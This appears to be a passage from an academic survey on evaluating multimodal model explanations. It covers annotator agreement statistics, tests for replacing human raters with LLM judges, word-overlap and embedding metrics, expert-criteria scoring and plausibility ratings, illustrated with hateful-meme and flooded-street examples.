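The studies below measured agreement on several kinds of judgment. In *VISEXMEM*, Roy, Leiter and Eger (2026) built a system that scores how well a caption matches an image and explains the score. Three master's students rated its explanations and those of three other systems from 1 to 5 for correctness, support from the image and caption, clarity and usefulness. They also flagged unsupported factual statements and rated any parts of the image that a system highlighted as evidence.

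| Study | What the annotators judged | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Hidden flaws* | A model's image description, medical knowledge and reasoning | Kappa 0.470, 0.562 and 0.698 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Explanations of figurative memes | Kappa 0.79 |
| Hee and colleagues | Fluency and relevance of human-written reasons | All three raters identical for 93.9% and 81.2% |
| Kmainasi and colleagues | Propaganda techniques, people against language models | AC1 0.77 |
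| Roy and colleagues | Explanation quality | Weighted kappa 0.59, with 89.5% within one point |
| Roy and colleagues | Unsupported statements | Kappa 0.42 |
| Roy and colleagues | Highlighted image regions | Weighted kappa 0.58, with 86.9% within one point |

Ranking the studies by these numbers would be wrong. James notes that scores from different coefficients are not always comparable, and that researchers often describe kappa values as "moderate" or "substantial" using a 1977 scale whose thresholds are not universally accepted.

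The medical figures in *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* come from only 34 internal-medicine cases. Additional physicians recruited for these cases saw the official answer and explanation, and rated each part of the model's explanation as correct, partially correct or incorrect. With so few cases, changing a single rating would move kappa by about 0.06 if chance agreement is around one half, so one or two cases could account for the gap between 0.470 and 0.562. The figures suggest that physicians can apply the scale with some consistency. They don't show how reliable the study's main results are in the other eight specialties, because only one physician rated each question there.

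Another result in the study suggests that the choice of rater matters. In specialties where physicians answered more questions correctly, they also tended to find flaws in more of the explanations behind the model's correct answers, with a rank correlation of 0.917. Some specialties may simply have had more flaws to find, but less knowledgeable raters may also have missed some.

The kappa of 0.79 for figurative memes is the highest in the table, but the two raters, the paper's first author and a student assistant, discussed the first 15 of the 90 memes to align their ratings. It therefore shows that two people can apply the criteria consistently after discussing them, but two strangers with the same written instructions might agree less. The kappa also covers all seven criteria together. If both raters usually give high scores for length and lower scores for correctness, that pattern can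 raise kappa even if they disagree about which explanations are correct.

Zhou and colleagues also report a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.42 for annotators' agreement on the original labels in FigMemes, one of their three meme datasets. Two raters can thus agree closely on whether an explanation supports a label that other annotators disputed.

For HatReD, Hee and colleagues report the share of reasons that received the same rating from all three raters. This is stricter than requiring two raters to agree, but it isn't corrected for chance, which matters because the average ratings were very high. Fluency averaged 4.97 out of 5. If 97% of the ratings were 5s and the rest were 4s, three raters choosing at random in those proportions would all give a 5 about 91% of the time, so the reported 93.9% is barely better than chance. The same calculation for relevance, which averaged 4.81, gives about 54%,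 well below the reported 81.2%. The relevance figure is therefore better evidence of agreement, even though it is lower.

In their 2026 study, Kmainasi and colleagues report an AC1 of 0.77 for propaganda labels, not for explanations. Two people labelled about 150 Arabic memes with techniques from a list of 23. The team merged their labels into one set, then compared it with labels from language models. The AC1 therefore measures agreement between the models and the merged set, not between the two people. That agreement may also be weaker than 0.77 suggests. If the team calculated the AC1 from a yes-or-no decision on each technique, most decisions would be "no", and two labellers who each picked three techniques at random would already reach about 0.71.

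The team did measure agreement on ratings of a model's written reasoning, but with a different index. It divides the variance of the ratings by the largest possible variance and subtracts the result from 1. Agreement among human raters was between 0.87 and 0.92. The index tends to be high because it compares the raters' disagreement with the most the scale allows. Three raters who gave the same text a 3, a 4 and a 5 would still score at least 0.75. Agreement between the average human rating and the average rating from two language models was higher, at 0.93 or more. Averages vary less than individual ratings, so this doesn't mean that the models agreed with people better than people agreed with one another.

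Roy and colleagues provide the most informative figures because they report kappa alongside near-agreement and measure factual errors separately. They calculated agreement on 30 image-caption pairs that all three students had rated, with four explanations for each pair. The students did not know which system had written which explanation. Near-agreement alone would not be very informative, since ratings that are all 4s and 5s are always within one point of each other. The researchers give this concentration of high ratings as their reason for reporting both figures for the highlighted regions.

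The weighted kappa of 0.59 is partly due to the choice of systems. Average usefulness ranged from 2.13 for the worst system to 4.85 for the best, and raters can agree more easily on differences that large than on which of two good explanations is better. Agreement was lowest, at 0.42, on whether an explanation contained an unsupported statement, even though this seems the most factual question. The two best systems had such statements in 8.1% and 10.3% of their explanations, a difference too small to show which system is more accurate, given how often the raters disagreed.

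Average agreement can also hide large differences between pairs of annotators. In a separate part of the study, seven annotators rated how well 30 images matched their texts. Their average weighted kappa was 0.60, but it ranged from 0.37 to 0.81 across pairs. With only two annotators, researchers can't tell whether the pair's agreement is unusually high or low.

### The same label for different reasons

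These coefficients don't show whether annotators had the same reason for a label. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) looked at this for pairs of sentences, where annotators decide whether one sentence follows from the other. In about 13% of the items, annotators chose the same labels but gave very different explanations, and some had in effect answered different questions about the same sentence.

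*LiTEx* (2025), which sorts explanations by type of reasoning, found that annotators could highlight the same words as important and give different explanations, or highlight different words and give the same one, so highlights alone don't show whether annotators agree. A follow-up, *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025), found that the type of reasoning predicted how similar two explanations were better than the label did, and that individual annotators favoured particular types of reasoning.

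Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, extended this work to images. They took 225 items from the text-only dataset behind e-SNLI-VE, all originally labelled "neutral". For each item, five annotators judged whether a sentence followed from a photo's caption, and the same five later judged it against the photo itself. Each time they gave a label, a reason and a confidence rating from 1 to 6.

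The researchers then compared each person's two reasons for the 170 items where the pattern of disagreement had changed, which gave them 850 pairs. Among the pairs with the same label and reasons that could be compared, the person gave a similar reason in 234 and a different one in 157 (about 40%). A second researcher checked 101 of the 850 pairs and agreed with the first on 89.1% of them (kappa = 0.74).

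These changes occurred within one person after the evidence changed, so they don't measure how often two people who look at the same photo have different reasons. They do show why an old explanation can fit a new input poorly even when the label stays the same, as can happen in e-SNLI-VE. Agreement on the gold label therefore doesn't justify relying on a single reference explanation.

### Noise or legitimate variation?

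One response to disagreement is to treat it as noise. This assumes that each item has a right answer, which annotators miss because they are careless, lack knowledge or have unclear instructions. The remedies are better instructions, more training and a majority vote. Several datasets described earlier, including HatReD, follow this approach.

Much disagreement about explanations fits this description. For example, a rater who knows the word "goyim" is right to reject the explanation described earlier that names Muslims as the target of an antisemitic meme. Counting an uninformed rater's approval as a valid perspective would make the evaluation worse.

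The opposing view is that people can understand the same input in different ways without anyone making a mistake. Researchers who hold this view call such disagreement "human label variation" and keep every annotator's answer. Riedler and colleagues provide some support for it. Showing people the photo instead of a short caption did not clearly reduce disagreement, as it should have if the main cause were missing information. Disagreement fell for 63 of the 225 items and rose for 85, and the average change was too small to distinguish from zero. With the photo, all five annotators agreed on only 92 items. They also remained fairly confident when they disagreed, with an average confidence of 4.76 out of 6 on photos that split them three to two, compared with 5.41 when they were unanimous.

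This evidence is limited because the researchers deliberately chose items whose labels were likely to change when a photo replaced the caption. Disagreement is probably less common on other items. A photo also contains many more details than a caption, and some annotators, even confident ones, may have overlooked or misread them.

A better way to tell error from real variation is to check whether a disagreement disappears once the annotators have the same facts. Two annotators who disagree about whether a street is flooded can look at the image again, but this won't help if they both see the water and disagree about whether the caption is sarcastic, perhaps because one of them thinks the writer enjoys driving through puddles. Disagreement should therefore more often be error when it is about correctness, and real variation when it is about plausibility. When a rating combines the two, such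 as a single score for "quality", it is impossible to tell which kind of disagreement a low kappa reflects.

Discussion between raters can correct mistakes, but it can also lead one rater to adopt the other's taste, and kappa rises either way. Researchers can keep the corrections and still measure the original disagreement by calculating agreement before the discussion and reporting what changed afterwards.

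### When can a language model replace an annotator?

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so many researchers prompt a language model, called an LLM judge, to score or rank explanations instead. They usually justify this by reporting how well the model's scores match people's, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how well one person's scores would match the others'.

Yao, Ghorbany and colleagues (2026) make that comparison for a simpler task in *Leveraging Multimodal LLMs for Built Environment and Housing Attribute Assessment*. Seven people rated the condition of buildings in 1,281 street photos. The best model they tried without further training had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the average human rating. The correlation between each person's ratings and the average of the other raters' also averaged 0.78. The model was therefore about as good as a typical rater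 at putting the buildings in order. But correlation ignores constant differences, so a model that rated every building one point too high would get the same score.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison into a statistical test. It needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 items, and works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator.
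2. For each item, measure how well the model's answer matches the remaining annotators, and how well the left-out annotator's answer does.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether the model's share is greater than the person's share minus a small allowance, which reflects the lower cost of using a model.
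5. Repeat for every annotator and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Two labels match if they are the same. For free text, researchers can instead measure how similar two texts are, so the test can also cover models that write explanations. Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets, which included language and image-and-text tasks. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some prompt.

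The test requires the same group of people to rate the items, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human ratings for each, then replaces one of the three with the model's rating. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human ratings and for the mixed ones. By default, the model passes if the method rules out, at the 5% significance level, that the replacement increases disagreement (1 minus alpha) by 10% or more.

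The difference between the two tests matters when nearly all explanations are good. Suppose a third rater joins case 1, also rejects six explanations, and shares two rejections with each of the others. A useless judge that accepts everything would then do better than each left-out rater slightly more often than it did worse, because the raters so often disagree about what to reject. It could easily pass the first test in its basic form, although Calderon and colleagues offer a modification for unbalanced labels. It would fail the second test, because it would lower alpha from about 0.29 to about 0.13, and the largest drop allowed is about 0.07.

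Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations with a standard step-by-step reasoning prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each model. Results depended heavily on the task. No model passed on Flickr8k-Expert, where experts rate how well captions describe photos. Of the image tasks, this is the closest to judging explanations. The experts' alpha was 0.87, so the allowed drop was only about 0.013, and the best model lowered alpha to about 0.85. That model was still quite consistent with the experts, but was a worse choice than another expert.

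One dataset, CIFAR-10H, had independent correct answers, so the test itself could be checked against them. The dataset is a collection of small photos that people sorted into ten classes. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Passing the test means little if the human annotators barely agree with each other. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once the annotators' alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Two of their image datasets, which record people's preferences between generated pictures, had an alpha of only 0.12.

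The test also favors models that preserve what annotators have in common, and in 49 of the 71 passes the model increased agreement. That is useful if disagreement is mostly noise, but it can erase a minority's view. In a simulation with two groups of annotators who held different opinions, a model that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated. Researchers who want to preserve both views can run the test separately for each group or use a stricter version that also fails a model for making the ratings too uniform.

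Neither test can detect a mistake that people and the model share, because a judge that accepts the same wrong explanations as the human raters will match them perfectly.

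## Closeness to the human-written explanation

If an item has a reference explanation, a program can score a model's explanation by its similarity to the reference. This lets researchers evaluate every new version of a model cheaply, without hiring raters. The oldest measures count shared words, and later ones compare numerical representations of meaning. Researchers now often ask another language model to compare the two texts.

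The flooded-street example shows how these measures differ. The reference explanation is "The street is under water, so the weather is terrible for driving and the caption means the opposite." Output A is a paraphrase of it, output B gives a traffic jam that isn't in the photo as the reason, and output C is an argument for the wrong label.

### Word overlap

BLEU dates from 2002, when researchers proposed it for evaluating machine translation. It measures how much of the explanation also occurs in the reference. For each length n from 1 to 4, it takes all sequences of n words in the explanation and calculates the share p_n that also occur in the reference. A sequence counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so repeating "the" doesn't help. The score combines the four shares:

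BLEU = BP × (p_1 × p_2 × p_3 × p_4)^(1/4)

BP is a penalty for short texts. It is 1 if the explanation has at least as many words as the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the number of words in the reference and c the number in the explanation.

ROUGE-L comes from research on automatic summaries. It finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has L words, the usual score is the harmonic mean of L/c and L/r:

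ROUGE-L = 2L / (r + c)

A has 17 words and the reference has 18. Their longest common subsequence is the seven words "the street is under water so driving", so ROUGE-L is 14/35, or 0.40. The table gives the scores for all three outputs and two other explanations. BLEU-2 uses only single words and word pairs.

| Explanation | Words shared with the reference | BLEU-2 | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
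| A (right label, right reason) | 11 of 17 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| B (right label, false reason) | 8 of 18 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.22 |
| C (wrong label) | 6 of 19 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.32 |
| "Nobody would take a car through that" | 0 of 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The reference with "snow" instead of "water" | 17 of 18 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

A scores higher than B and C on every measure, as it should. But ROUGE-L ranks C above B even though C supports the wrong label. C and the reference both contain "the", "street", "for", "and", "the" and "caption" in that order, and ROUGE-L gives "for" and "and" the same weight as "street". BLEU-4 gives B and C a score of 0 because neither shares a four-word sequence with the reference. Zeros are common for single sentences, so researchers often pool the counts over a whole dataset or use a variant that avoids zeros.

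The last two rows show a more serious problem. The correct explanation about the car scores 0, while the false one with "snow" scores far higher than A. That one word makes the explanation false, but an overlap measure gives it no more weight than any of the other seventeen words.

### Embedding similarity

BERTScore, from 2019, tries to recognise the same meaning in different words. A language model turns each word or part of a word into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. Words with similar uses get similar embeddings. BERTScore then matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other:

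- Recall = (1/r) × Σ_i max_j sim(r_i, e_j)
- Precision = (1/c) × Σ_j max_i sim(r_i, e_j)
- BERTScore F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here r_i is the embedding of the i-th word in the reference, e_j is the embedding of the j-th word in the explanation, and sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction. The exact scores depend on which language model supplies the embeddings.

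This helps with synonyms, so BERTScore gives A credit for "miserable" where the reference has "terrible". "Nobody would take a car through that" no longer scores 0, because "car" is related to "driving". But the false explanation with "snow" would still score very high, because snow and water appear in similar contexts and the other 17 words are identical.

### How well the older measures worked

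In 2021, *e-ViL* tested ten automatic measures against human ratings. Four models each explained 300 answers in each of three datasets, which gave 3,566 explanations after the team excluded 34 without valid ratings. Annotators judged whether each explanation justified the answer, and the team converted their responses to a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the rank correlation between these ratings and four of the measures. METEOR is a word-matching measure that also accepts synonyms and different forms of the same word.

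| Measure | All datasets | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.216 | 0.373 | 0.139 | 0.038 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.238 | 0.399 | 0.131 | 0.050 |
| METEOR | 0.288 | 0.438 | 0.186 | 0.113 |
| BERTScore | 0.293 | 0.431 | 0.189 | 0.138 |

Even BERTScore, the best measure overall, accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the human ranking. All four measures did best on VQA-X, where many explanations are short and predictable. On VCR, which asks about people's motives and likely actions in film scenes, BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L had no statistically significant relationship with human judgment. *e-ViL* suggests that answers in VCR can be explained in more ways. The study only included explanations for correct answers, so it doesn't show whether these measures can detect an explanation that defends a wrong answer.

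The team nevertheless used automatic measures to choose its models' training settings, because collecting human ratings for every setting would have cost too much. This compromise is common, but it means automatic measures can affect the models even if people later rate the results.

Hee and colleagues reported both kinds of score when they introduced HatReD, the dataset of human-written reasons for hateful memes. They trained six small models on it. The best, a text-only model called T5, reached a BLEU of 0.190, a ROUGE-L of 0.392 and a BERTScore of 0.479. People then rated the explanations from 1 to 5. The models' average fluency ranged from 4.34 to 4.87, close to the 4.94 for the human-written reasons. Their average relevance to the implied hate was only 2.28 to 3.11, compared with 4.35 for the human-written reasons.

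Word overlap was a poor guide to relevance. A model that combined RoBERTa and GPT-2 had a BLEU of 0.068, while VL-T5, which also used the image, had 0.180. Yet people rated the RoBERTa and GPT-2 model's explanations slightly more relevant, at 2.68 against 2.60. HatReD's fixed templates may partly explain this, because once a model learns the template, its explanations will share words with the reference even if they name the wrong group.

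In one of their examples, a meme presents an elderly white man as the face of terrorism, and the reference says that it ridicules white people. T5 wrote "vilifies the muslim by suggesting that they are terrorists". T5 couldn't process images and relied on a caption that described only a "senior man". When the researchers added "white" to the caption, T5 wrote the same sentence with "white" instead of "muslim". The wrong and corrected explanations therefore share eight of their nine words.

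### A language model compares the texts

An LLM judge can in principle recognise that "muslim" and "white" are the words that matter most in that sentence. Mei and colleagues use one to evaluate ExPO-HM, their system for explaining and detecting hateful memes. The judge, GPT-4o mini, receives the reference from HatReD and the model's explanation and label. It rates from 0 to 10 how well the explanation matches the reference. A score of 9 or 10 means that the explanation "captures all key points", 5 or 6 means that it captures some of them, and 0 means that it is completely wrong or unrelated.

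In the flooded street example, A should score near the top of this scale because it covers both the water and the contrast with the caption. B covers the contrast but gets the reason wrong, so it should score in the middle or lower. C should score very low. The explanation with "snow" is harder to place because the judge has to look for key points from the reference, but the scale doesn't specify how much to deduct for a false point. A lenient judge could decide that the explanation captures most of the key points.

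The scores depend heavily on the choice of judge. Mei and colleagues had five judges score the same explanations from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. The table compares the original model with versions trained with GRPO (standard reinforcement learning for correct labels) and with ExPO-HM.

| Judge | Original model | GRPO | ExPO-HM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 5.0 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
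| GPT-5 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.5 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.0 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 5.2 | 5.9 | 7.0 |

All five judges rank ExPO-HM first, but its score ranges from 5.0 to 7.0. GPT-5 gives ExPO-HM the same score that GPT-4o mini gives the original model, so scores from papers that use different judges can't be compared. Small differences between models can also reverse depending on the judge. Gemma-3 scores a version fine-tuned on labels 0.3 points above the original model, while gpt-oss scores it 0.1 points below.

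Mei and colleagues also had three crowd workers rate how helpful each explanation was for understanding the meme, on a scale from 0 to 4 (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.71). The average rating was 1.6 for GRPO and 2.2 for ExPO-HM. A rating of 2 means "partially helpful" and usable only with major edits, so even ExPO-HM fell well short of what a moderator would need.

The researchers converted these averages to a ten-point scale, 4.1 and 5.5, and concluded that people and LLM judges agree closely on the relative improvement. A comparison of two averages doesn't support so strong a claim. The two sets of ratings could agree by chance on which system is better, and they might still pick out different explanations as bad. The people also saw the reference when they rated the explanations, so their ratings aren't a fully independent check on whether closeness to the reference makes an explanation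 helpful.

A third check uses no reference at all. Conditional decision entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the label once it has written an explanation:

H(d | e, x) = −Σ_d p(d | e, x) log p(d | e, x)

Here x is the meme, e the explanation and d the label. The researchers sample 16 explanations for each meme and average the result. Across 60 training runs, lower entropy went with higher scores from the LLM judge (correlation −0.78). However, this correlation compares training runs rather than individual memes, and better training can both make a model more decisive and improve its explanations without one causing the other. A model can also be completely certain after writing a false explanation.

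### When the judge receives the label

The prompt from Mei and colleagues identifies the meme as hateful and includes the model's label, so the judge has enough information to tell when that label is wrong. A reworded version also caps the score at 2 if the model labeled the meme harmless. Average scores changed by no more than 0.2 points, which suggests that GPT-4o mini was already giving most of these explanations low scores.

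A low score is reasonable in such cases, because an argument that the meme is harmless can't match a reason why it is hateful. But the average score then partly measures classification accuracy. Suppose two models' explanations both average 6.5 when the label is right and 1 when it is wrong. If the first model labels 75% of the hateful memes correctly and the second 90%, their overall averages are about 5.1 and 6.0. The second model looks almost a point better at explaining, even though its explanations of correctly labelled memes are no better. ExPO-HM is also a more accurate classifier than the GRPO version, so some of its advantage may come from better classification. Reporting the average for correctly labelled memes separately would show how much of it does.

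HatReD is also limited because it contains only hateful memes. If a model wrongly flags a harmless meme and writes a convincing reason, there is no human-written explanation to compare that reason with, so the mistake doesn't affect the score.

### Do judges and people give the same scores?

*Learn Before You Judge* allows a closer comparison. Its system, ProKDA, trains a model first on background knowledge about memes and then on their labels. GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 and three master's students rated explanations from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The table shows the average ratings for Qwen2.5-VL-7B before and after ProKDA training.

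| Quality | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 2.93 → 4.25 | 2.20 → 3.83 | 2.35 → 3.94 |
| Readability | 4.34 → 4.78 | 4.50 → 4.87 | 4.47 → 4.79 |
| Soundness | 2.83 → 4.23 | 1.98 → 3.56 | 2.14 → 3.67 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.73 → 4.21 | 2.08 → 3.74 | 2.39 → 4.06 |

People found the original model's explanations very readable but often unsound, as they did with HatReD's first baselines. GPT-4o mini gave higher scores than people did for the three qualities other than readability, and its score for the soundness of ProKDA's explanations was more than half a point above theirs. GPT-5 scored the same three qualities slightly lower than people did, but its scores were usually closer to theirs than GPT-4o mini's were.

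These numbers also offer a limited test of whether a judge favors text in its own style. GPT-4o, a larger relative of GPT-4o mini, wrote the background knowledge on which ProKDA trained. If GPT-4o mini strongly favored that style, its scores should have risen more than people's did. They rose less on informativeness, soundness and persuasiveness. For soundness, the rise was 1.40 points in GPT-4o mini's scores and 1.53 in people's. GPT-4o mini may still favor the style, since its scores started higher and had less room to rise, but the comparison shows no sign that shared style produced the result.

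Length is harder to separate from quality in another test, which compared ProKDA's background knowledge with explanations that GPT-4o wrote directly from the meme and its human labels. For 100 memes, the LLM judges preferred the background knowledge more than 80% of the time for informativeness and for consistency with the reference, and people showed the same tendency. The background knowledge consists of answers to three separate questions about the text, the picture and their combination, so it may simply have been longer, and a longer text is more likely to include what the reference mentions.

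The prompt for the four ratings defines soundness partly as consistency with the meme, but it gives the judge only the reference and the model's explanation. HatReD's references are short and often don't describe the picture, so the judge can't check a claim such as "the man is holding a flag".

### Agreement on individual explanations

To find out whether a judge can identify bad explanations, researchers have to compare its score for each explanation with people's scores. Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) did this for image classification in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*. Four models classified photos of flowers, pets, textures and everyday objects and explained their choices in one of four formats, from ordinary sentences to formal logic. The judge, a small version of GPT-5, rated nine qualities from 1 to 5. It received the image but no reference explanation,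 so its scores don't measure closeness to a human-written explanation, but the study shows which qualities an LLM judge can assess.

Three researchers rated 192 of the explanations, with two researchers rating each one. The first column of numbers gives the rank correlation between the judge and the average human rating. The second gives the correlation between the judge and another judge, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, on 3,504 explanations.

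| Quality | Judge and people | Two judges |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the main features of the image | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Easy to understand | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Follows the instructions | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Names features that set the class apart | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Logical coherence | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Specificity | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Conciseness | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Makes no false claims about the image | 0.38 | 0.34 |
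| Counts things correctly | 0.23 | 0.17 |

The judge did worst on the two qualities that depend most directly on facts. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues argue that this doesn't make it unreliable, because nearly all explanations scored close to 5 for avoiding false claims, so there was little difference to rank, and because people also struggled to count consistently. Both points are plausible, but if false claims are rare, the judge's main task is to find them, and a correlation of 0.38 gives little reason to trust that it can. The researchers did not report how well the human raters agreed with each other, so it is unclear how much better than the judge another person would have done.

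The study also reports a much higher figure of 0.92 for conciseness, but this is a "tolerance-weighted agreement" rather than a correlation. It gives 1 point if the judge and a person choose the same score, 0.75 if their scores differ by one, and 0 otherwise. Average conciseness was between 4.81 and 4.97 in every format, so a judge that always answered 5 would probably do about as well.

The higher correlations also call for some caution, because the sample gave equal weight to all four formats and the models were much worse at formal logic than at the others. Coverage of the image's features, for example, averaged 2.31 for formal logic and at least 3.62 for each other format. A judge can get much of the ranking right just by giving formal logic low scores. Agreement may be lower on ordinary sentences alone, which are what moderators and doctors would read.

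Another result bears on whether judges favor explanations for labels they consider right. For explanations in ordinary sentences, the judge's score for logical coherence had a correlation of 0.36 with whether the label was correct, the highest of the nine qualities. This score is supposed to rate the argument, which can be coherent even when the label is wrong. The judge may have marked down arguments whose conclusion didn't fit the image. Or the arguments for wrong labels may really have been weaker, since a model that calls a poodle a terrier has to argue from evidence that doesn't fit. The human ratings can't show which happened, because the raters were shown whether each label was correct, which could have influenced them in the same way.

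### Expert criteria instead of a single reference

All of the reference-based measures above are limited by their reliance on one person's explanation. In *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2026) replace that explanation with a list of criteria for the whole task. They worked with five medical experts, three cosmologists and two psychologists on seven datasets, which include text, images and measurements over time. For each task, an OpenAI research tool searched the literature and drafted a list of what matters for the prediction. The experts then removed wrong criteria, added missing ones and revised the list until they agreed on it. One criterion for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is that an age above 65 increases the risk.

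A language model, GPT-5-mini, then scores each explanation as follows:

1. Split the explanation into claims, each of which states one fact and makes sense on its own.
2. Discard claims that the input doesn't support or that don't help explain the prediction. On average, 76.8% of claims remain.
3. For each criterion k, collect the related claims into a group G_k. A claim can belong to several groups.
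4. Rate how well each group matches its criterion: 1 for a complete match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for none.
5. Give each claim the highest rating among its groups, or 0 if it has no group or was among the discarded claims.
6. Average the ratings of all n claims from the first step.

In symbols, where g(k) is the rating of group G_k:

score = (1/n) × Σ_i max g(k), taken over all criteria k whose group contains claim i

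The groups matter because some criteria depend on several facts at once. For example, one sign of sepsis requires at least two symptoms from a list, and an explanation may mention them in separate sentences.

For the flooded street, suppose the criteria for sarcasm are that the words express a positive view and that the image contradicts it. A claims that the caption praises the weather, that the street is under water, and that driving there would be miserable. All three claims fit, so A scores 1. B's claim about a traffic jam fails the check against the photo and gets 0. If the claim about miserable driving counts as a partial match, B scores (1 + 0 + 0.5)/3, or 0.5. "Nobody would take a car through that" shares no words with the reference, but it scores at least 0.5 if the evaluator treats it as a partial match with the second criterion. The false claim about snow gets 0, provided that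 GPT-5-mini detects that the photo has no snow.

The score averages over the claims in the explanation, not over the criteria, so it fails to penalize leaving out an important criterion, although adding an irrelevant remark lowers it. For example, an explanation that consists only of "The caption praises the weather" would score 1 without mentioning the flood.

A high score also doesn't mean that the prediction is right. Havaldar and colleagues count "The patient is NOT at risk as they are 37" as a complete match with the age criterion because it considers age as an expert would, but that patient could still develop sepsis. Unlike the judge for ExPO-HM, this method therefore mostly separates the quality of the reasoning from the accuracy of the label.

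Six doctoral students in machine learning, trained by the experts, checked the method by reviewing 35 explanations with 295 claims. Havaldar and colleagues report substantial agreement. The experts each reviewed 10 to 20 claims for their own dataset and mostly accepted the ratings, though the medical prompts needed further revision first. Because the experts had helped refine the prompts, their approval is weaker evidence than approval from outside reviewers would be.

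Criteria of this kind suit tasks where the same sorts of evidence matter every time, as age and temperature do for sepsis. The relevant evidence varies more between hateful memes. A general criterion could require an explanation to identify the people in the picture, but it couldn't include the fact that the girl in one particular meme is Anne Frank. Without a reference explanation that names her, GPT-5-mini would have to recognise her from the picture.

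## Plausibility to human readers

Closeness to a reference doesn't show whether an explanation makes sense to readers. In *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?*, Hessel, Marasović and colleagues (2022) had language models explain the jokes in captioned cartoons from *The New Yorker*. GPT-3's explanations shared slightly more wording with the human-written ones than GPT-4's did (BLEU-4 scores of 5.07 versus 4.99 out of 100). But people who compared the two models' explanations preferred GPT-4's 93% of the time.

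Plausibility is how convincing readers find an explanation, and it requires more than fluent language. One model tested in *e-ViL* was given a photo of people in a street and the sentence "The people are flying kites at the beach", and wrote "People cannot be flying and flying at the same time." The explanation is grammatical, but hardly anyone would find it convincing.

Plausibility also differs from correctness. *Humor in Pixels* (Ryan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) shows a comic in which a rocket is about to hit Santa Claus. GPT-4o recognised Santa and the rocket, but said that Santa was hijacking the rocket. Someone who hadn't seen the comic would have little reason to doubt this explanation.

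Strictly speaking, an explanation is persuasive if it changes the reader's mind. Someone who already considers the flooded-street post sarcastic can find output A's explanation plausible without changing their mind. To measure persuasion, researchers need to know which label the reader chooses before and after reading the explanation. Many studies instead use "persuasiveness" to mean how convincing readers find the text, which is plausibility.

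### How e-ViL collects ratings

*e-ViL* recruited more than 200 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, all with at least 98% of their previous work accepted. The procedure has several safeguards:

1. The rater first does the task, for example by choosing a label for an image and a sentence. The team discards the ratings of anyone who gets it wrong. This makes raters think about the image before they judge an explanation, and it catches people who click at random.
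2. The rater then sees one explanation from a person and one from a model, without knowing which is which. This prevents a general preference for people or machines from affecting the ratings. The human-written explanation also gives raters of different models the same point of comparison.
3. For each explanation, the rater answers the question "does the explanation justify the answer?" with "yes", "weak yes", "weak no" or "no". These count as 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The question directs attention to the link between explanation and answer, so good grammar alone shouldn't earn a high score.
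4. The rater marks any faults: the explanation doesn't sufficiently justify the answer, misdescribes the image, or makes no sense. For example, "because it's cloudy" is not enough to justify the answer that the sea is not calm. Without this step, a low score wouldn't show what was wrong.
5. Three people rate each explanation, and the team averages their scores so that one person's taste matters less.

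The team also collected ratings for one model at a time, because a very poor explanation from one model could make another model's look better.

Suppose three raters judge output B, which wrongly cites a traffic jam to explain the flooded-street post. If two answer "weak yes" because the general idea is right and one answers "no" because there is no traffic jam, the score is (2/3 + 2/3 + 0)/3, or 0.44. Averages can also hide disagreement, since one "yes" and two "no" answers give 1/3, the same as three "weak no" answers.

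The human-written explanations averaged 79.3 on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows the four models' scores and the share of their explanations with each fault.

| Model | Average score | Misdescribes the image | Insufficient justification | Makes no sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-UG | 68.5 | 15.9% | 25.0% | 7.4% |
| RVT | 62.8 | 20.4% | 24.2% | 12.0% |
| FME | 60.1 | 21.8% | 23.1% | 13.7% |
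| PJ-X | 59.2 | 25.0% | 26.4% | 8.9% |

e-UG did best mainly because it described images more accurately and wrote less nonsense. It was no better than the others at justifying its answers. RVT came second even though it made little use of the image. The researchers attribute this to GPT-2, the language model that wrote its explanations, which could produce convincing text without relying much on the picture. These models are far behind current ones, but the result shows why a single plausibility score needs a separate record of factual errors.

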